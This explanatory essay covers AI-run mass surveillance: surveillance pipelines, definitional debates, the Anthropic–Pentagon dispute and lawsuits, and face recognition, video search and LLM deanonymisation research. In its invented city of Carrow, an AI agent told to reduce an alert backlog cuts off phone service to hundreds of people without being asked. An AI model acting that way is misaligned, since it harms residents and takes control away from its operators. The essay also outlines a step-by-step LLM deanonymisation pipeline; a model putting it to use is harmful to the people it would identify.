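# Government mass surveillance run by AI, and the danger that the system is hacked or acts on its own

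## How a government surveillance system is put together

Mass surveillance is the gathering or examining of information about a whole population, or a large group within it, without prior suspicion of each person. In targeted surveillance, an investigator has a reason to suspect someone and often has to persuade a judge of it before tapping their phone. Governments have long done both. Mass surveillance was limited mostly by labour, since a state could store far more recordings, messages and location records than its staff could examine, and most of what it held on most people stayed unread. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, can examine this material for a small fraction of the cost. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, warns that because AI reduces the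 time and labour needed to process personal data, governments and companies can act on more of it.

Targeted and mass surveillance are harder to separate in practice than by definition. When London's police use live facial recognition, a camera films everyone who walks past, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an officer looks at any match before approaching. Only the people on the list are targets, but the software has to examine every face to find them. The Metropolitan Police say they scanned 4.2 million faces last year and made more than 1,100 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That is about one arrest for every 3,800 faces. If a face matches no one on the watchlist, British forces delete its data within seconds, Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports.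 People disagree about whether such a brief check by a machine counts as surveillance of everyone.

### From live viewing to automatic analysis

Closed-circuit television (CCTV), in which a camera feeds a private screen, began as a way to watch something from a safe distance. The historian of science Anna Gielas, in an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA), dates the first well-documented system to 1942, when the German authorities installed one at Peenemünde on the Baltic so that engineers could watch rocket launches from a bunker. (Léon Theremin may have set up a camera for the Kremlin around 1927, but the evidence is sparse.) These early systems did not record, so they were of little use unless someone was watching the screen. From the 1970s, videotape let investigators review the pictures after a crime, and in the 1990s, cameras that send video over the internet let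 a guard in one country watch a warehouse in another.

The amount of surveillance footage grew without any increase in the attention available to watch it. In *AI Has Made Video Surveillance Automated and Terrifying*, Bruce Schneier recalls a bored guard watching a dozen screens, and video that was kept for only a few days because storage was expensive. Guards were also less effective than they seemed. The US Justice Department found that a viewer's attention fades after about 20 minutes, the NZ Herald reported.

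Software that examines the video itself spread during the 2010s. In Russia the change began in 2015, when NTech Lab, a company with ties to the state, took on the job of installing cameras that send images to a server for analysis. Before then, cameras saved video to memory cards, which someone could take out and view after an incident, as the surveillance researcher Ksenia Ermoshina explains in Modern Ghana's *Putin’s paranoia*.

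### From sensor to action

A modern surveillance system works in sequence. Sensors produce records, identifiers link the records to a person, a database joins them, software analyses the result, a person or a program decides what to do, and the decision is carried out.

Cameras are the most visible sensors. Plate readers are cameras that photograph every passing vehicle, turn its number plate into text and note the make and colour. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the system alerts officers in the area if the plate is on a list of vehicles the police are looking for. Phone companies know roughly where each phone is from the mast it connects to. Wiretaps copy calls and messages from the network, often through an entry point that the law requires companies to provide for the state. Russia's interception system, SORM, is one example, and Veridica's *The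 Surveillance State* counts it among the foundations of the country's digital surveillance. Governments also buy personal data from data brokers, companies that gather it from apps, cards and websites.

Most of these sensors can monitor the same group of people at once. *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, Konstantin Troitskiy's report for the human-rights organisation Memorial, describes how Russia monitors foreigners. The state takes biometrics (measurements of the body, such as a face image or fingerprints) with the visa application and inspects the traveller again at the border. It then uses video cameras, internet monitoring, voice recognition, checks on transport and hotel stays, and a tracking app at registration.

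Few of these records contain a name. The UK government's standard for police plate readers (2026) defines plate data as the registration number the system has read, together with the camera's location, the time and any images. Plate readers in Raleigh, North Carolina, do not collect the driver's identity, address or phone number, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. But a plate number is an identifier, which is a value that stays the same from one record to the next and that another register connects to a person. Anyone who can also search the vehicle register can find the owner. A face can be used in the same way once a state has a register of faces. Russia's central biometric database holds the data of 68.5 million people, according to the head of a Russian face-recognition company cited in Biometric Update's *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public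 life*. Identifying the person behind a record that contains no name is called deanonymisation.

Identifiers such as number plates make the joined database possible. One reading of a plate shows that a car was on a certain road at ten past eight. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) points out that a network of readers can reconstruct where the car has been over days or weeks. With phone locations and payments added, the operator (the government body that runs the system and whose instructions the system should follow) has something close to a diary of the car's owner. Joining the data is often the hard part. In late 2023 Russian cities had 1.2 million cameras, but only half of those that the state had paid for fed into a centralised regional system, and the authorities had no access to private ones, according to Meduza (2023). In response, the digital ministry planned a single platform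 that would reach regional systems and the cameras at apartment-building entrances, with five million cameras in the country by 2030.

AI has changed analysis more than any other step. Some programs do one narrow job, such as reading licence plates or comparing faces. A language model, which is an AI system trained on text, can read, summarise, compare and write documents, so it can condense a year of someone's messages into a page. A vision-language model also takes in pictures, and its user can search or monitor video by typing an ordinary sentence. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of asking for an alert whenever someone is "behaving suspiciously". An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as databases, browsers or code. If asked for a file on a named person, an agent could look up the person's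 car, fetch the records of where its plate was read, search the person's messages and write a summary, choosing each step as it went.

The analysis produces a match, a flag or a score, which a rule or a person then turns into a decision. Most systems send an alert when the strength of a match passes a set threshold. Some alerts will be false positives, in which the system flags the wrong person. In April 2026 police detained a Russian rock musician at a railway terminal in St Petersburg because a camera system had misidentified him as a Ukrainian public figure on the state's wanted list. Officers checked his face, pulled his hair to make sure it was not a wig and let him go, according to Infobae's *Vigilancia centralizada* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*.

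The last step is an action, such as a stop, a fine, a block or an arrest. A surveillance system whose output triggers such actions is a control system, whether or not a human approves each one. The action does not have to involve an officer in the street. In March, Vlad, a 28-year-old photographer whom Infobae also describes, received a summons through a state app to a compulsory military medical examination. The app also notified him that he could not leave Russia until he complied.

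Anton Frolov, an executive at the company RVi Group, describes Moscow's system in *Умные глаза мегаполиса*, an article in the regional newspaper Подмосковье сегодня. He says more than 287,000 cameras send their video to a single data centre, where about 30 algorithms recognise faces, read number plates and detect such things as the start of a scuffle, an unusual crowd or an abandoned bag, and then alert the staff. Frolov is promoting the technology, so his remarks about how well it works deserve some caution. The layout he describes is easier to believe, because *The New York Times* also found that the city's cameras were linked to biometric databases.

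### Some figures for scale

Ermoshina counts 508,000 AI-equipped cameras in Russia in 2023, of which 216,000, or 43 per cent, were in Moscow. *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a 2024 ministry figure of more than a million cameras of all kinds, around 230,000 of them in Moscow, with a third connected to face recognition. A camera total is therefore not very informative unless one also knows what software the cameras are connected to.

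The largest network of license plate readers in the United States belongs to Flock Safety, a private company that leases cameras to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Flock told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that it had over 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Pew Research Center compares this figure with a volunteer map with roughly 110,000 and a private researcher's list with as many as 175,000. Flock says its cameras read more than 20 billion vehicles a month, and Jalopnik's *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras* repeats that figure. This is about 60 reads a month for every person in the country.

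British police use number plate cameras at 12,076 locations, according to a Home Office minister in Parallel Parliament's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026). The UK government's *National ANPR Service (NAS) and National ANPR Strategic Platform (NASP)* (2025) reports over 90 million plate reads a day, which works out at about 40 a month for each inhabitant.

Very few license plate reads trigger an alert. *Fred Flock Cameras by the Numbers*, by Steve Watkins, uses police department figures from Fredericksburg, a small city in Virginia. The department's 11 Flock cameras made 451,649 unique plate reads in 30 days. Over the same period, officers received 462 alerts about vehicles on a list, including alerts from the readers in their patrol cars. The 11 cameras therefore produced at most about one alert for every thousand reads.

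Totals for the number of cameras worldwide are guesswork. IBTimes Australia's *10 Countries With The Most CCTV Cameras In Public Spaces Worldwide* gives an industry estimate of one billion, with 700 million of them in China, while Gielas cites industry estimates of 4.3 billion.

### An invented city and three dangers

Carrow is an imaginary city with a million residents and 20,000 cameras, about the density IBTimes Australia gives for Moscow. The operator, Carrow's security department, receives the location of every phone from the phone companies and the text of messages through built-in access. Software joins all this into one file per resident and each night gives every resident a risk score from 0 to 100, supposedly the likelihood that they will take part in serious violence. When a score passes 90, an agent gathers further records, writes a short explanation and sends an alert to the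 nearest police patrol.

Carrow is fictional, but its surveillance budget can be estimated from real prices. Stanley estimated in March 2025 that a commercial vision-language model could analyse video for roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, analysing video from every camera in Carrow around the clock would cost $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year. If guards did the work instead, each watching a dozen screens, the city would need some 1,700 on duty at any moment, and most of them would stop watching closely after 20 minutes.

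Three things can go wrong in Carrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. For a surveillance system, "misuse" is too broad because it covers both a government that turns the system on its critics and an outsider who breaks in, so it helps to ask whose purpose the system is serving.

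A surveillance system that harms people may be serving its operator's purposes. For example, a police department might decide that attending opposition rallies should raise a resident's score. The software does as instructed, and patrols start to visit people who have broken no law, even though the system has not been hacked or malfunctioned. According to the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), several people who attended the funeral of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024 were detained over the following days, reportedly because the authorities had identified them from CCTV or online videos. The operator is also responsible for ordinary false positives, since the department chose to act on scores that it knew would sometimes be wrong.

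Or the system may be serving someone else's purpose. A system is compromised when a person or organisation gains access to it, or power over it, without the operator's authorisation. A foreign intelligence service might copy Carrow's phone locations to learn where the mayor sleeps, or a criminal gang might lower its own members' scores and raise a rival's. According to United24 Media, Israeli intelligence reportedly used footage from Iran's own traffic cameras to locate the meeting at which Ayatollah Ali Khamenei died. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) reports that Russia's security services, concerned about the same risk, later shut down parts of the camera system protecting Vladimir Putin.

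The remaining danger is self-directed action, in which an AI system pursuing a task or goal does something its operator did not order and would not have approved. This can happen without a bad order or an intruder. Suppose the department tells Carrow's agent to reduce the backlog of open alerts. The agent finds that residents whose phones no longer work generate no new alerts, so it uses its access to the phone network to cut off service to several hundred people. The agent read its records correctly but took a step nobody had asked for, whereas a camera that misreads a muddy plate makes an error in a task its operator did order.

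## What counts as mass surveillance when a machine does the reading

Carrow's software scans the messages of a million people every night, but city staff read only the few that end up in an alert. Whether the city is watching a million people or a few dozen depends on when surveillance begins. It might begin when the state collects a record, or only when a person looks at it. It might also begin when software produces an inference about someone, such as a risk score, even if nobody reads it.

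The simplest test case is footage that nobody views. Suppose a station camera records to a disk that overwrites itself after a week, and no one ever plays it back. The passengers were under surveillance if collection is enough, but not if surveillance requires a viewer or an inference. The second answer seems more natural, since nobody learned anything about them. But because the footage was collected, the police could have looked up any passenger's movements for a week, and the passenger could not have known whether the police had done so. Still, if collection alone is enough, the unplayed disk and Carrow's nightly scoring count equally as mass surveillance, although the passengers have much less to fear than the residents of Carrow.

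American intelligence officials have preferred to count data as collected only when a person looks at it. Schneier's 2014 essay *Surveillance by Algorithm* quotes a 1982 Pentagon manual, since replaced, under which information counted as "collected" only once an intelligence employee had received it for use in official duties. A senator asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans, and he said no. Clapper maintained that this was not a lie by comparing the stored data to a library in which officials open very few of the books. Schneier replies that a friend with thousands of unread books at home has still collected books.

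### Posner's argument and the replies to it

In December 2005, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, published the best-known defence of the view that surveillance requires a human to look. President George W. Bush had just admitted that the NSA was intercepting communications without court orders. Posner argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that critics were wrong to see a grave threat to civil liberties.

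Posner argued that the agencies take in so much data that computers have to search it first, for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. Because a computer is not sentient, he reasoned, this search cannot invade anyone's privacy. If anything, it protects privacy by keeping most of the material from intelligence officers. Officers then read what is left. Posner saw only one valid reason to forbid this, the fear that officials would use the material to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He thought this danger was remote because the American government leaks so much that the public would soon find out.

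The claim about sifting has some merit. A program that scans an embarrassing message and discards it harms the writer less than an officer who reads it, and British police rely on similar reasoning when they delete unmatched faces within seconds. But the claim holds only if the program discards what it scans and nobody can change what it looks for.

Schneier argues that surveillance occurs when someone could look at people's data, whether or not anyone does. A Google executive once dismissed fears about software scanning people's email by comparing them to embarrassment at being naked in front of the family dog. Schneier replies that a dog cannot remember the details or tell anyone, whereas a computer may keep a copy or alert a person, and it makes decisions that the person being watched cannot check. His example is the British agency GCHQ, which collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo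 users, a surprising number of them sexually explicit. GCHQ limited how many staff could view the images, but this did not reassure him.

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller argues against Posner that machine analysis leads to a breach of privacy whether or not the machine understands the data. If it does, something that understands has had access to private information. If it does not, its output is only a probability, and a human has to examine the data to complete the analysis, which breaches privacy too. Müller thought it almost universally agreed that computers of the time did not understand, so his argument relied on the human examination. He noted that even supporters of data mining held that a machine's match should not trigger law enforcement automatically, and added that a match is not, by itself, legal ground for a human to start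 reading.

Müller's dilemma assumes that a human finishes the analysis, which is less plausible now that a control system can issue a fine or cut off a phone without an officer doing so. If language models also don't understand anything, the dilemma misses the case where software acts on people's messages but nobody who understands them has read them. On Müller's account, no one's privacy has suffered in that case.

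The ACLU argues that people dislike being monitored because they fear that something they say or do will have bad consequences for them. Until now those consequences have mostly come from other people, but once computers can cause them too, people have the same reason to fear computers. This seems the better answer to Posner because it does not depend on what machines understand. When a Carrow resident's score brings a patrol to the door, the resident is affected in the same way whether or not the software is sentient.

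### Location data for sale

Agencies can buy data instead of collecting it themselves. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history, and in June 2026 it extended the reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies read these rulings as limits on compelling a company to produce records, so they buy app location data from willing brokers without a warrant, court order or subpoena, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains.

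The known purchases of data are large, though the Pentagon has not revealed their full extent. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency receives smartphone location data that includes users inside the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. The FBI's director confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys data too. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

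According to the Pentagon, such purchases are not mass domestic surveillance. None of the three definitions easily supports that view. The state obtains the records whether it buys or demands them, and it presumably buys them so that a person or a machine can examine them. The Pentagon's position adds the condition that the state must have compelled someone to hand over the data, which makes no difference to what the state can learn from it. The best case for the condition is probably that the government uses no special power when it buys what a broker would sell to other customers, but unlike an advertiser with the same records, the government can arrest people.

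### Americans' messages in foreign intelligence

In foreign intelligence, the state collects the data itself, and the argument is about whom it is watching. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target particular foreigners overseas without a warrant for each. Analysts start from a selector, such as the target's phone number or email address, and the agency intercepts the target's communications. A special court approves the procedures but has no part in choosing the targets. There were almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

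When an American writes to one of those targets, the message ends up in the database too. The NSA calls this "incidental" collection and has consistently refused to say how much of it there is. The FBI has run millions of searches for information about Americans in databases that include these messages. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the programme kept running over the summer under approvals the court had already given.

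A presidential order, Executive Order 12333, allows broader collection abroad. It does not require a target, and no court supervises the collection. Under one programme the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and stored the recordings for 30 days.

The government does not class either programme as domestic surveillance, because neither is aimed at Americans. That distinction matters little to an American whose emails are in the database anyway, unless something stops officials from searching for her. The surveillance court found the FBI's breaches of the search rules "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Both episodes came to light,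 as Posner would have predicted, but the prospect of exposure, which he relied on to deter political misuse, had not prevented them.

The search rules also assume that an analyst looking for an American has to type something that identifies that person, such as a name or an email address. That term triggers the restrictions and leaves a record for auditors. But a language model can search by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organising a protest, it can identify someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though nobody entered that person's name. The model finds particular Americans by going through all Americans' messages, so a rule that applies only when a human searches for a specific person may never apply.

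### Records the state already holds

Suppose an agency has lawfully bought or intercepted years of records and now runs a language model over all of them. It collects nothing new, and no officer reads anything until the model has finished. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog who consulted an expert in national security law, describes how a model could search every message in a large database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. They read the law as allowing the government to do this with most data it has bought from a company. The labour involved used to discourage this, but AI removes most of it.

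A workable definition of mass surveillance has to include both gathering data and examining it, even when a machine does the examining. Inferences have to count because scoring every citizen gives the state an assessment of each person that it did not have the day before and can act on. The collection view wrongly implies that the surveillance happened years ago and the scoring adds nothing, while the human-look view wrongly implies that it has not happened yet. Gathering has to count too, because otherwise an archive of everyone's messages would be considered harmless until someone ran the model, when it would be too late to object to the archive.

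This definition is broad enough to cover both London's face scans and the station disk that nobody plays. The breadth does no harm as long as the label is not used to decide whether a system is justified. That depends more on how long the records are kept, who can search them, and what can happen to the people a search finds.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a disagreement over this definition ended up in court. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the American AI company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do,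 according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law was not written to address. The company also thought that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Claude would then be acting on its own, which could happen even if the user meant well.

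Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats seemed inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

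Amodei publicly refused two days later. His statement for Anthropic gave an example of what the company wanted to rule out. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He wrote that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

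Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and noted that this was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Both sides may have been sincere but meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term covers only what the law already forbids, a ban adds nothing to a contract for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic seems to be after control when it insists on one. But if the term includes running Claude over purchased location data, "all lawful uses" allows what Anthropic refused to support.

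Anthropic's statement supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and its prohibition protected only Americans. It is unclear whether the prohibition would have kept Claude away from Americans' messages in the Section 702 database, and it would not have protected the foreigners whose messages are there.

The Pentagon also made an argument about authority that does not depend on how mass surveillance is defined. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued more practically that a military dependent on an AI system faces uncertainty if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei had conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and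 he offered to help it move to another supplier. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) supports neither side on who should set the limits. It objects to the military and a company deciding in closed negotiations how far the public can be surveilled, and it blames Congress for failing to write the limits into law. That objection is hard to answer, because a restriction in one company's contract lasts only until the customer finds a different company.

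### What OpenAI signed

Within hours, on 27 February, Hegseth and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced an agreement in principle for the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models instead. Altman said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The published part of the contract, as Astral Codex Ten quotes it, lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

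OpenAI said it was confident that the department could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, citing existing law, its own technical safeguards and the continued involvement of its staff. It also said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the terms. The anonymous critics were not persuaded. They argue that a contract allowing whatever the law allows adds no restriction of its own, and that the law permits bulk analysis of purchased data. The clause about lawful purposes does not mention a date, and their expert doubted that it would hold the department to the law as it stood at signing. The technical safeguards might prevent such surveillance if OpenAI can use them to block lawful requests, but the company had published too little for outsiders to tell. The critics wanted journalists and lawmakers to ask, among other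 things, whether OpenAI's models would help analyse Americans' purchased data in bulk.

In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic's punishment went beyond losing the government as a customer. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter formally designating it a supply chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

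The lawsuits concern whether the government could lawfully label Anthropic a security risk, and there are two because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. They do not ask a court to define mass surveillance, and they do not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company has never challenged.

Anthropic won the California case on 27 August. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The judge found no basis for believing Anthropic would do this, and the government no longer claimed that the company had a back door into Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

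The Pentagon won the other case. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 that the department could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a statute that covers "any person", hostile or not. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not think it mattered whether Anthropic could reach the model after delivery, because the way the company trains Claude could already limit what the military can do with it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the statute applies to the company's actions whatever its motives.

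On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while the California court's injunction blocks the wider ban.

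## How AI turns stored records into knowledge about a person

Amodei objected to the Pentagon's terms partly on the grounds that AI can assemble scattered records into a picture of any person's life. AI does this mainly through four techniques. Face recognition links an image to a person, video search finds events in footage, language models work out who wrote a text and what the writer is like, and record linkage joins the results into one profile. Much of this depends on turning a face or a year of posts, for example, into a list of numbers that a computer can compare with millions of other lists.

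### Matching a face

A face recognition program first finds the face in an image and usually rotates and crops it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then converts the picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Developers train the network by showing it many photographs and adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people do not. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Engineers call an enrolled person's vector a template and a collection of templates a gallery.

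To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their vectors. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. Suppose each face were represented by only two numbers. Then (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0.

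Face recognition programs score how similar the faces in two pictures are. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, warns that these scores are not probabilities and that each developer uses its own scale. A score of 0.96 therefore does not mean a 96 per cent chance that both pictures show the same person. The operator chooses a threshold, the score at which the program reports a match. With a higher threshold, the program reports fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator is looking for. Detectives with a photograph from a crime scene can skip the threshold and look through the most similar faces themselves, whereas an automatic boarding gate needs a high one.

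False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people with probability f, and treat the comparisons as independent. A search for someone who is not among the N people in the gallery then returns at least one wrong person with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is one in a million, this probability is about 1 per cent for a watchlist of 10,000 people and nearly 100 per cent for a gallery of 12 million. Searching a national gallery therefore requires far more accurate matching than searching a short watchlist.

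The best programs now come close to this on good photographs. NEC (2026), a Japanese technology company, reports an error rate of 0.06 per cent in NIST's search of still images of 12 million people. Its French competitor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it has since taken first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, but gives no error rates. Both companies are advertising, but NIST runs the tests itself on images it keeps from developers. NEC does not give the false alarm rate that accompanied its error rate, so it is hard to know how well its program would perform on a watchlist with the same settings.

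Faces are harder to recognize in surveillance video because people move, look away from the camera and appear in blurred or compressed images. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports a test of 31 algorithms from 11 developers. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the algorithm failed to identify. NIST set each threshold to allow a certain number of false positives over the whole test, such as 10 in 48 hours of concourse footage.

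| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| News footage of celebrities | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

News footage remained difficult because celebrities often turn away from the camera and the gallery pictures were uneven. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but was much less accurate at 650 metres, even though the subjects were cooperating. These results are for the best algorithms. Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm makes a large difference, so a city with an older or cheaper product should expect worse results.

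### Searching video by description

A face search requires an image of a face, so it would not help a detective in Carrow who wanted to find two unknown people exchanging a bag. Older systems could detect only the events that a developer had prepared for, such as someone crossing a line. To make footage searchable in ordinary language, developers train two networks together on captioned pictures, one for the images and one for the words, until the networks produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is a well-known example.

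As video arrives, the system takes frames or short clips, converts each into a vector and stores the vector with the camera's location and the time. When the detective types "two people exchanging a bag", the text network turns the phrase into a vector, and the system ranks the frames and clips by how similar their vectors are to it. The search is fast because the system did most of the computing when the footage came in.

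The ranking is rough because a still image of two people near a bag looks much like one of two people exchanging it. A vision-language model can examine the most promising clips, several frames at a time and in order, and discard those in which the bag never passes from one person to the other. It may still return a courier with a parcel, or someone holding a friend's bag while the friend ties a shoe, because the model can detect that a bag changed hands more easily than it can determine why.

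The detective can then take a face or a number plate from the clip and search for that, or save the description as an alert for new footage. The police don't have to know what to look for when the footage is recorded, because they can search it later for as long as they keep it.

### Inferring traits and names from text

People reveal more in writing than they intend. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The writer gives no city or age, but the vocabulary suggests the Gulf, and Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. Someone who was at school in 2010 is probably now between 28 and 33. Other Gulf cities have industrial areas too, so Doha is only a good guess, which further posts could strengthen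 or rule out.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a program can make such guesses from a person's whole posting history. The program picks out the jobs, places, relationships and habits in each post, links them in a network and records which post each came from. It then queries GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about one trait at a time. On 269 invented users, it got 86.7 per cent of 700 answers right across eight traits, including income, occupation and place of birth.

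The researchers also tested the program on 208 real users of the discussion site Reddit, who had written 93,591 comments. It was right 84.6 per cent of the time, but this figure covers only age and sex. It got sex right in 88.5 per cent of cases, where random guessing would be right about half the time, and a predicted age range counted as correct if it contained the user's age. Giving GPT-4o each user's whole comment history worked better, at 92.1 per cent, but failed for seven users whose histories were too long to fit.

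When making a prediction about a Reddit user, the model typically cited only about 3 per cent of that person's comments. Given only those comments, it still found the right answer 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent when given the same number of random comments. A user who knew which comments to delete could therefore protect themselves by removing only a few.

Deanonymisation goes further and names the writer. A few facts are enough to single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex identify 87 per cent of Americans. About 40,000 postcodes, 29,000 birth dates over 80 years and two sexes give roughly 2.3 billion combinations for some 340 million people, so most people have a combination that no one else shares. In phone data, four records of where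 someone was and when are enough to identify 95 per cent of people.

Until recently, an attacker needed such facts in neat columns or had to pay an investigator to find them. Lermen and colleagues built a system that works on ordinary posts:

1. A language model reads an account's posts and summarises the identifying details, such as the writer's profession, city and interests.
2. The software converts the summary into a vector and retrieves the most similar profiles from a large pool.
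3. A language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the account and picks one or declines to choose.
4. The model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards guesses below a threshold.

They tested it by matching 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their own names, to a pool of about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of guesses were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the matches. An older method that compared cities, employers and similar attributes found 0.1 per cent. Without the comparison in step 3, the system found only 4.4 per cent.

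In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per user. At that price, trying to identify one account for each resident of Carrow would cost $1 million to $4 million.

This result probably overstates how well the method works, because all 338 people in the sample had publicly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the identifying details. People who want to stay anonymous tend to be more careful. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent correctly named nine of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could check by hand, and misidentified two.

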